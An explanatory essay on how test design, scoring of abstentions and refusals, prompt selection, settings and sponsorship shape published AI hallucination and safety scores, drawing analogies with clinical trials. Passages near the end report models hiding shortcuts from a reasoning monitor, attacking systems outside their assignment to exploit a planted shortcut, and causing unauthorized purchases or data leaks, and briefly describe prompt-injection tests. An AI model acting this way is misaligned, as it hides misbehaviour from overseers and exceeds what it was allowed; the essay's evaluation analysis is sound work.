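No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question itself so that the model's choice to guess or decline can reflect the penalty.

The researchers first tried this on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. On SimpleQA's ordinary questions, which do not mention scoring, o4-mini was more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0%, but it declined only 2.6% of the questions while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2%. When the researchers told both models that there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%. o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often. The figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini had been right to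 decline, since answering about 62 more questions in every hundred gained it only about six more correct answers.

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether a developer would want to adopt a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise declines. They ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without this check. Each cell shows the score out of 100, first without the check and then with it.

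| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Net score, scoring not stated | Accuracy, scoring stated | Net score, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy on ordinary questions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it improves every result when the scoring is stated.

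The table supports using penalties more strongly than it supports telling models about them. The check improves all four net scores even when the models aren't told how they are scored. The gain of one or two points in accuracy under stated scoring may simply come from having a second try. The researchers had told the models never to decline in that case, so they changed the check to let each model choose the better of its two answers.

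However, stating the rules does affect the models without the check. GPT-5's net score rises from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, because they decline more often when told that errors lose points. Claude Opus 4.5 declines less often when told that wrong answers carry no penalty, and its accuracy rises from 37% to 46%. With ordinary questions, it had declined about a third of the test, so its accuracy understated how many questions it could answer correctly. At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

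Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. They ran the models at their default settings and did not equalize costs, so the table is not a fair comparison of developers. They sorted responses only into correct, incorrect and abstained, with no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess". Questions that state no confidence threshold are also closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. A model that follows a stated threshold perfectly may still misjudge the stakes when a user asks about a lift without mentioning a penalty for error.

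### Patients who stop the treatment

Medical researchers face a similar question when patients stop taking a drug. Suppose doctors give 100 patients a drug and another 100 a placebo. Forty patients on the drug stop because it makes them sick. Of the 60 who carry on, 42 recover, as do 12 of the 40 who stopped. Everyone in the placebo group carries on, and 54 recover.

A per-protocol analysis includes only the patients who followed the plan. The recovery rate is then 70% in the drug group and 54% in the placebo group, so the drug seems to work. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the drug, and the recovery rate is 54% in both groups. Statisticians generally trust the intention-to-treat result more because the frailest patients may have been the most likely to stop taking the drug. In that case, the 60 who continued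 had better prospects from the start than the placebo group.

The rate of wrong answers among attempted questions resembles a per-protocol result, because it excludes the questions each model declined. gpt-5-thinking-mini's rate of 54% covers fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions, while o4-mini's 76% covers almost all of them. The questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined were probably harder than those it attempted. Accuracy, the rate of wrong answers among all questions, and the net score keep every question in the denominator, as an intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient. Artificial Analysis's rate has no close equivalent in trials, but it is a little like reporting a drug's side effects only among the patients it failed to cure, a group that shrinks as the drug becomes more effective.

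A model that declines a question differs from a patient who drops out of a clinical trial because the model's result is known. The patient still recovers or fails to recover, but if researchers lose touch with the patient, they have to estimate the missing result, perhaps by assuming the worst. When a model declines, the result is the "I don't know" that the user reads, which is usually worse than a right answer and better than a wrong one. A tester who counts it as a failure is judging what it is worth to the user, and this judgement favours models that guess. Another difference is that a developer may deliberately train a model to decline, whereas drug companies don't want patients to drop out.

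Unlike doctors, testers can also find out what the model would have answered by asking the same question again and telling it to guess. Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini.

### Refusals in tests of dangerous knowledge

A model may also decline a question it could answer, because its safeguards classify the subject as dangerous. The 2025 grading instructions for AA-Omniscience group these refusals with "I don't know" answers, although a refusal of this kind doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

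Refusals can greatly change a model's score in some subjects while barely changing its overall score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing firm Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with an optional fallback to the older Claude Opus 4.8 for any question Fable 5 refused. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. Counting its refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th, which means Opus 4.8 had supplied about 40% of the right answers credited to Fable 5. The same change lowered Fable 5's score on the firm's overall index by only about a fifth of a point.

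Customers will get roughly 93% performance with the fallback switched on and roughly 56% with it switched off, but neither figure measures how much science Fable 5 knows.

When a model declines a question on a test of dangerous knowledge, the tester doesn't learn whether it knows the answer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant with multiple-choice questions it had created with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover all five stages of making a biological threat and ask for practical know-how that is obscure to people outside the field. The expert baseline is 80%. The model refused some of the questions or gave deliberately incomplete answers, so OpenAI scored the test in two ways. GPT-5.5 Instant scores just above the baseline if these responses count as correct, and below it if they don't.

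Counting refusals as successes is the cautious choice when a high score indicates danger, because someone might find a way around the refusals. It would make no sense in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI says it reports scores both with and without refusals counted as successes to avoid underestimating what the model can do. The model's true level of knowledge probably lies between the two scores.

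OpenAI describes the lower score as "excluding" refusals, which could mean counting them as failures or removing the refused questions from the test. Suppose a model gets 76 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, and refuses 6. It scores 82% if refusals count as successes and 76% if they count as failures. If the tester removes the refused questions, the score is 76 out of 94, or 81%, which is above the baseline again. OpenAI also calls the lower figures "original scores", which suggests that it counted refusals as failures.

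The other biology tests in the card were inconclusive. GPT-5.5 Instant beat the median expert at solving problems in virology experiments but scored below the expert baselines on two sets of open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI still treated the model as High capability in biology and applied the safeguards for that level.

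## Which test is chosen and under what conditions

Without web access, 40% of gpt-5-thinking's answers on SimpleQA were wrong. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that the model got 95.1% of the same test right when it could search the web. A hallucination rate depends on the prompts and the test conditions, and changing either can affect the rate more than switching to a better model would.

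### OpenAI's three prompt sets

GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI has three prompt sets for the model: "user-flagged failures", "high-stakes" prompts, and "factuality-heavy" conversations, which it calls its primary set.

OpenAI chose prompts on which models are likely to hallucinate, so it warns that the resulting values "do not reflect production prevalence". Using such prompts is a sensible way to compare models because it makes differences easier to detect. If a model errs in 1% of ordinary conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will find about ten errors, and a model that errs a third less often will make about seven. That difference could easily be chance. On prompts where the first model errs 30% of the time, the same improvement would reduce errors from about 300 to 200, which is unlikely to be chance.

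But the rates say little about ordinary use. Suppose a model errs on 20% of high-stakes prompts, 10% of factuality-heavy ones and 1% of everything else, and that these make up 2%, 18% and 80% of conversations. The overall error rate is then

0.02 × 20% + 0.18 × 10% + 0.80 × 1% = 3%.

Readers cannot do this calculation for GPT-5.5 Instant because, in the card's hallucination section, OpenAI gives neither the shares nor an error rate for the remaining conversations.

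### Documents, memory and search

Other testers use very different tasks. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* compares how often models hallucinate when they summarize short documents, as judged by Vectara's own evaluation model. The model being tested has all the information it needs in the document, so a low rate doesn't show that it knows much. Fan and colleagues argue that such tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the document. In AA-Omniscience, by contrast, the model gets no document and has to answer from memory.

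Google's FACTS benchmark has separate tests for several of these tasks. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these accuracy scores:

| Task | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied text | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Memory only | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Web search | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Images | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

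Gemini 3 Pro scores 21 points higher than GPT-5 when answering from memory but slightly lower when both work from a supplied text. Claude Opus 4.5 is 46 points behind Gemini from memory and only 11 behind with search. Abstentions may explain part of its low score from memory, since it also declined to answer about a third of SimpleQA questions in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The first row, where the three models are fairly close, is the relevant one for a law firm that wants a model to summarize its own files.

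### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult even for models that can search the web. Their test, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns.

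HalluHard requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated grader looks for the source and reads the full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the claim. One model, for example, correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. For programming, the grader instead marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function call. HalluHard's average therefore combines three claim-level rates with one response-level rate.

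These are the hallucination rates for two models from late 2025, first without web search and then with it:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

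GPT-5.2 Thinking has a lower average than Opus 4.5 without search but a higher one with it. Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming with search than without it, as did GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal cases.

OpenAI's own test found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims. HalluHard's rates are much higher partly because many of its questions concern obscure details, and partly because it counts a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a wrong reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported, compared with 51.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, although the grader could read them. A product that lets the model open PDFs might do much better.

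The grader also makes errors. In a check of only about 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with human judges 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The two human judges agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Grading errors of this size matter less for rates of 30% or 50% than they would for a rate of 0.8%.

The length of the conversation also affects the result. On subjects that require citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again. In programming, the hallucination rate fell in later turns, probably because users' requests tend to narrow from building a program to fixing one function. A test with one question per conversation would miss both effects.

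A test can also mislead if it uses the wrong kind of difficult question. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about artworks and research papers that were obscure or made up. The models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up ones. A developer that tested only whether its model recognizes fictitious papers would probably get a reassuring result, while users asking about real but little-known papers would get more false answers.

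### Prompts that an earlier model got wrong

OpenAI's user-flagged set contains prompts selected because earlier models made errors on them, so a new model can look better than those models even if it isn't.

Suppose an old and a new model each err in 10% of all conversations, though often in different ones. A developer builds a test from 1,000 conversations in which users flagged an error by the old model. The new model errs in 300 of them, which is more than 10% because some questions are hard for both models. The old model erred in all 1,000, but its answers vary, so it errs in only 500 when the developer runs it again. The new model therefore seems to make 40% fewer errors than the old one.

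| Test | Old model's error rate | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10% | 10% |
| Past errors of the old model | 50% | 30% |
| Past errors of the new model | 30% | 50% |

Running the old model again removes only part of the bias. Without the rerun, the comparison would have been 100% against 30%. The rerun removes the errors the old model made by chance but leaves those it makes consistently. A fairer test would use a random sample of conversations, or equal numbers of past errors from each model, which in this example would give both models a rate of 40%.

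OpenAI seems to rerun its older models, since it notes in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that comparison values come from those models' latest versions. But it says only that the flagged conversations came from users of "prior models". If most of the errors were GPT-4o's, the set would put GPT-4o at a disadvantage but might be reasonably fair to GPT-5.3 Instant, the model that GPT-5.5 Instant replaced. If most were GPT-5.3 Instant's, the comparison would strongly favour GPT-5.5 Instant.

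The hallucination section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card keeps only one prompt set, user-flagged conversations, and also measures how often the model repeats the specific error that the user flagged. This second measure favours a new model even more, because each flagged error came from an earlier model.

OpenAI recognizes the same effect elsewhere in the Astra card. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts less often than Astra did, which OpenAI calls "expected" because it had designed the prompts to break earlier models. In the hallucination section, OpenAI warns that error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use, but it doesn't warn that the comparison between models may be skewed.

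### Settings

More reasoning does not reliably reduce hallucinations. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate was between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. Fan and colleagues suggest that models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

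The reasoning level used in a test can change a published score substantially. OpenAI first listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on a test of recent software vulnerabilities, then at 11.5%. It told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI's launch post for Astra now gives 5.5%.

According to a general note in the post, scores are also the maximum at any effort level. Picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate performance. If a model is equally good at five effort levels and each measurement has a standard error of two points, the best of the five will on average be about 2.3 points too high. Two scores for the same model may also come from different effort levels.

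Testers must also choose a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Forlini reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar environments, with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one.

Safeguards can also change the size of an improvement. OpenAI tested whether its models would cause harm, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data, while doing office tasks. Without a policy that tells the model when to ask for the user's approval, the rate of bad outcomes was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for the newer Astra, a reduction of 82%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a reduction of 63%. The comparison without the policy shows more about what the new model learned, while the one with the policy is closer to what customers will notice when they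 switch.

A model's name may not identify the exact version tested. OpenAI says in the launch post that it tested the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in its API and some ChatGPT products, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different.

### Versions of a test

Scores can also change without any change to the model. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for three of its tests. On AA-Omniscience, it replaced Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Together with an update to another test, these changes moved most models' scores on the company's overall index by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

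In October, the company also removed questions from AA-Omniscience that had become too easy to separate the models. Most net scores fell, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new question set and not to any decline in the models. The hallucination rate behaves differently because its denominator leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model gets 4,200 of 6,000 questions right and 1,200 wrong, and declines 600. If the tester removes 3,000 questions that the model got right, the results change as follows:

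| Measure | All 6,000 questions | Remaining 3,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% |
| Net score | 50 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 67% | 67% |

A sharp fall in a model's hallucination rate between the two versions could come from a different effort level, a new grader, an updated model, or the removal of questions it had got wrong, but not from the removal of questions it had answered correctly. For instance, Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate on the new version is for its "high" setting, so comparing it with an older result at another setting would not be fair.

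The hallucination rate is also less precise than accuracy because it is based on fewer questions. Artificial Analysis asks each of the 3,000 questions once, and Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% is based only on the roughly 630 it missed or declined. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way for that rate and about one and a half for accuracy. Small differences between the leading models' hallucination rates may therefore be due to chance.

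Sebastian Raschka republishes these scores in an online gallery. He stores the date he collected the scores because both the tests and the results keep changing. He also checks the exact model and index version before updating a score.

### GPT-5.5 Instant's 52.5%

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), reports that the model made 52.5% "fewer hallucinated claims" than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of about 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These results come from different tests and use different comparison models, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

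The figures are for different models. Artificial Analysis's figure is for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, which OpenAI calls GPT-5.5 Thinking in the Instant card to avoid confusion. GPT-5.5 Instant is a separate model that OpenAI deploys at low effort.

The two figures would be compatible even if they did describe the same model. OpenAI's 52.5% is a reduction in false claims relative to the previous model, so it would fit a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. The 86% is the rate of wrong answers among only the questions that GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly. If the model got 55% of all questions right, it would have answered about 39% of them wrongly. GPT-5.5 also had to answer those questions from memory, while OpenAI's prompts ask for ordinary responses on medicine, law and finance. An outside test would contradict OpenAI's figure only if GPT-5.5 Instant made as many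 false claims as GPT-5.3 Instant on similar prompts.

A model can make "fewer hallucinated claims" simply by writing less, and OpenAI describes the new model's answers as tighter. If they contained 20% fewer claims, a 52.5% fall in the number of false claims would be only a 41% fall in the share of claims that are false. Shorter answers probably don't explain the result in medicine, though, because GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench Professional, the test for clinicians, were 21% longer than its predecessor's.

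The 52.5% reduction, on high-stakes prompts, is also the more flattering of the two figures in the post. The reduction on user-flagged conversations was 37.3%. This is slightly less than the 40% apparent reduction between two equally good models in the invented example above, so on its own it is weak evidence of progress. The 52.5% is stronger evidence, unless OpenAI also chose the high-stakes prompts because earlier models got them wrong. OpenAI gives no figure in the post for its primary set, the factuality-heavy prompts, although it charts those results in the card. Readers who remember "52.5% fewer" may mistake it for an average across all uses, but it describes the area where OpenAI found the largest gains.

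### Three rates for GPT-6 Astra

In September, readers could find three different accounts of how much GPT-6 Astra hallucinates:

| Where | Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Conversations in which users flagged errors | Charted | "Substantially fewer" errors |
| Launch post | OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| AA-Omniscience | Short questions answered from memory | 92% | 51% |

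The 4.2% figure probably has little to do with factual questions. OpenAI's launch post lists the benchmark under alignment, next to tests of whether the model respects restrictions. The post also describes a test of "hallucinations" about the model's own capabilities, and says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so this is very likely the same test. A typical error might be the model claiming it can send an email when it has no access to email. This would also help explain why Reuel and Hardy found hardly any details of the benchmark in the system card, where the hallucination section covers only user-flagged conversations.

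The figures also changed after OpenAI first published them. Forlini found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, and that both were back to their original values by the next day. The change briefly made Astra look almost five times better than Sol, instead of about three times better. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. A difference of a few points can halve a rate of 4.2%, though it would hardly matter for a score of 80%.

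The AA-Omniscience rates concern factual questions. They imply that wrong answers fell by roughly half from Sol to Astra, which is consistent with the "substantially fewer" errors in the system card.

Artificial Analysis's result is arguably better evidence of the improvement than OpenAI's. The user-flagged conversations may include Sol's own past errors, which would put Sol at a disadvantage. Jackson and colleagues checked that their questions were hard enough in 2025, before Sol or Astra was available, so that selection should not favour Astra over Sol.

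The size of the improvement still depends on which reasoning setting people use. Artificial Analysis ran Astra at its highest effort setting, but OpenAI found especially large gains at very low reasoning settings. Customers who want quick answers may therefore see a bigger change than AA-Omniscience measured, although they may also get more errors in total.

### One attack or fifteen

Tests of prompt injection have a similar problem. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

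OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries, so attacks succeeded in 0.21% of them. Gray Swan's is the estimated chance that at least one of fifteen attempts works in a given scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, the chance over fifteen would be

1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 3.1%.

Repetition therefore accounts for only part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If some scenarios are easier to attack than others, the expected figure is lower than 3.1%, because successes would cluster in the easier ones. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have worked at least 0.59% of the time on average, almost three times as often as OpenAI's.

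For Sol, the same calculation gives 44%, well above the 27.0% that Gray Swan found. OpenAI's attacks were therefore more effective than Gray Swan's against Sol but less effective against Astra. From Sol to Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 by OpenAI's measure and about three by Gray Swan's.

A likely reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train Astra to resist attacks and to test it internally. Gray Swan selected its 1,810 attacks from contests, so they are a better guide to how Astra handles attacks it was not trained on. But the contests were held months before Astra's release, and attackers who can study Astra and adapt to it may do better.

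Which number a customer needs depends on the threat. If an agent reads 10,000 pages with hidden instructions, and each has a 0.21% chance of working, about 21 will succeed. If an attacker can keep trying against one company, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters more, and the attacker has no reason to stop at fifteen attempts.

### Surrogate outcomes

Doctors often want to know whether a drug helps patients live longer, but a trial may take many years to show this. Researchers therefore sometimes measure a surrogate outcome, which is quicker or easier to observe and which they expect to predict the result they care about. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes.

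Surrogates can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. A large randomised trial called CAST then found that two of the drugs increased deaths, even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (13 October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large safety improvement, even though part of the drop came from the model becoming less open. Google gives this as a reason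 not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol across more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. Astra was also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, less visible misbehaviour, or both.

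Tests that check what the model did are more informative here. In one, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks with a planted shortcut, which they could exploit only by attacking systems outside their assignment. Sol attacked those systems in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The difference suggests that at least some of the improvement is real, though OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks.

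User-flagged errors are a surrogate too, because users can flag only the errors they notice. A user may spot a wrong date for a famous battle but not a wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug. If a new model makes fewer obvious errors and more subtle ones, it could do well on the flagged conversations while misleading people more often.

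## Who runs and pays for the test

Developers make most of the choices described so far, and they also pay for the tests and sell the models. Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have studied clinical trials run under the same arrangement. They found sponsorship bias, a systematic tendency for results or conclusions to favour the interests of whoever pays for the study.

Sponsorship bias differs from fraud in that nobody has to invent data or write anything untrue. It tends to favour the sponsor, whereas ordinary errors hurt the sponsor about as often as they help and largely average out over many studies. It is harder to distinguish from the effect of a sponsor having the better product. A drug company that drops its weak drugs early and pays for large trials of only the promising ones will get mostly favourable results, and they may all be correct.

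### The medical evidence

Most trial reports declare who funded them, so researchers can sort trials by funding and compare the results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that had done this. It is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

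Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to have results that favoured the sponsor's product (a risk ratio of 1.27). If 60% of other studies favoured a product, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The gap was wider for conclusions, which were 34% more likely to be favourable in sponsored studies, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. In six of the papers, researchers also checked whether conclusions agreed with results. Agreement was less common in sponsored studies (a risk ratio of 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.98), so some of the bias comes from how companies describe their findings.

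The reporting of harms did not appear to differ. This weakens the comparison with AI a little, because a hallucination rate is closer to a measure of harm than of benefit. But developers advertise a fall in hallucinations much as drug companies advertise a benefit.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard ratings of a study's risk of bias could not explain the gap. These ratings cover such things as whether researchers assigned patients at random and whether doctors knew who was taking which drug. A trial can do well on all of them and still compare a new drug with too small a dose of the old one.

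The risk ratio of 1.27 cannot by itself rule out that sponsors had better products. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) addressed this more directly by examining trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in about nine in ten of these trials. The results often contradicted each other, as reflected in the paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*.

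Suppose drug A is better than drug B, and each maker runs ten fair trials comparing them. A should win nearly all twenty, so the sponsor's drug would win about half the time. If B's maker knew it would lose and ran no trials, the sponsor's drug could win nearly every time without bias, but no trial would show B beating A. So when each drug wins in its own maker's trials, the trials must differ in some way that matters.

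The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports a similar pattern in 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials with only industry funding and in 80.1% of those that also had other funders. The first percentage is about 1.15 times the second, but the paper reports the difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which could be mistaken for a threefold difference. Trials with mixed funding may also have addressed riskier questions, so the extra funders did not necessarily cause the difference.

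### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

Lundh and colleagues say a sponsor can influence a result through how it frames the question, designs and conducts the study, analyses the data, selects what to report and words the conclusions (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017).

Suppose drugs A and B each help 50 of 100 patients at the usual dose. A tends to cause weight gain and B tends to cause restlessness. A's maker could get a favourable result in any of these ways:

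- **Comparator:** It compares A with an old drug that helps only 35 patients, and leaves B out.
- **Dose:** It gives B at half the usual dose, which helps only 40 patients, or at double the dose, which makes many more of them restless.
- **Outcome:** It makes restlessness the main measure of side effects and puts weight in a table near the end.
- **Analysis:** It leaves out patients who stopped taking the drugs, if more of them stopped taking A.
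- **Wording:** It finds no difference in how many patients improved, but concludes that A is "effective and well tolerated".

B's maker can do the same in reverse, and both companies can then publish accurate papers in which their own drug does better. Each choice can also have a respectable reason. For instance, some clinics might prescribe B at half the dose.

A company can also leave a whole trial unpublished. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials*, which compares published articles with the US Food and Drug Administration's records, lists two unpublished trials of aripiprazole and two of ziprasidone.

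AI developers face close equivalents of most of these choices. For example, running a rival's model at a lower effort setting would be much like giving drug B at half the dose.

### Exceptions

Studies without industry funding sometimes report larger effects than studies with it. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this pattern after pooling 49 animal studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Conclusions still favoured the drug more often in the industry-funded studies (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 without industry funding), but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

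A likely reason for the smaller effects is that companies use animal studies to decide whether to pay for trials in people, and a false success at that stage is expensive. AI developers also run some tests mainly to inform their own decisions. A company has good reasons to want an accurate answer about whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and less reason to be strict about a score that appears only in a launch post. But the same test often both informs the company's decisions and supplies a score for the launch post, and a worrying result can delay a profitable release.

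*Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?* also seems to contradict Heres and colleagues. It reports that, on average, patients were no less likely to stop treatment if they were taking the sponsor's drug, both in blinded trials and in open ones, where people know who is taking which drug. But its main purpose was to compare blinded trials with open ones, so this may mean only that blinding made no difference to any bias towards the sponsor's drug.

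*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* looked at reviews about artificially sweetened drinks and weight, and found favourable results in three of the four sponsored by the sweetener industry but in only one of the 23 without industry sponsors. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias by the usual ratings, so readers could not have used those ratings to tell which reviews to distrust. With only four sponsored reviews, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

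### Developers' scores and outside scores

AI has no established figure comparable to the 1.27 in medicine. To get one, researchers would need to find many cases where a developer and an outsider ran the same test on the same model, and check whose score is usually higher.

The closest evidence comes from published results collected by Reuel and colleagues. In 181 groups of results, more than one organisation had reported the same metric for a model, and in 94 of those groups (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. This main finding shows how often organisations disagree, but not whether developers report higher scores. Some groups may compare two organisations that did not develop the model, and the 5% threshold does not account for chance.

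If all 94 disagreements were between a developer and an outsider, and neither side tended to get higher scores, the developer's score would be higher in about 47 of them and rarely in more than 57. A count of 80 would be strong evidence that developers tend to get higher scores, but it would not explain why. The developer might have used better prompts or a better harness because it knows its own model well. Different harnesses also produced GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

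Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators disclose more about their tests than developers do. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature, while developers had filled in 0.0%. Part of the reason may be that some outside results come from testing software that records the settings automatically. But developers have these settings too, and could publish them with almost no effort.

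For nearly all model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, and it was usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of scores on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks by itself, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Outsiders therefore do most of the public safety testing in the collection, but they cannot repeat a test whose prompts the developer keeps private, such as OpenAI's test on user-flagged conversations.

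### Private variants on a public leaderboard

An outside test can favour a developer if the developer controls which results become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. At the time, the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries.

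In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the rating scale that such leaderboards normally use, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival.

Part of the gain can come from luck. If ten variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of ten points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. The researchers entered private variants on the real leaderboard and confirmed that submitting several could bring an advantage, even when the models were identical or differed only slightly.

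Luck of that size would not be enough to produce a gain of 100 points. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, a gain that large requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, so voters must like some variants much more than others. Picking a variant that people really prefer is ordinary product development, and its high score may be accurate. But a rival that enters one model gets only one chance, and readers who see only the winner cannot tell how many variants lost. Voters may also reward a friendly tone or a confident answer, so the favourite variant is not necessarily the most truthful.

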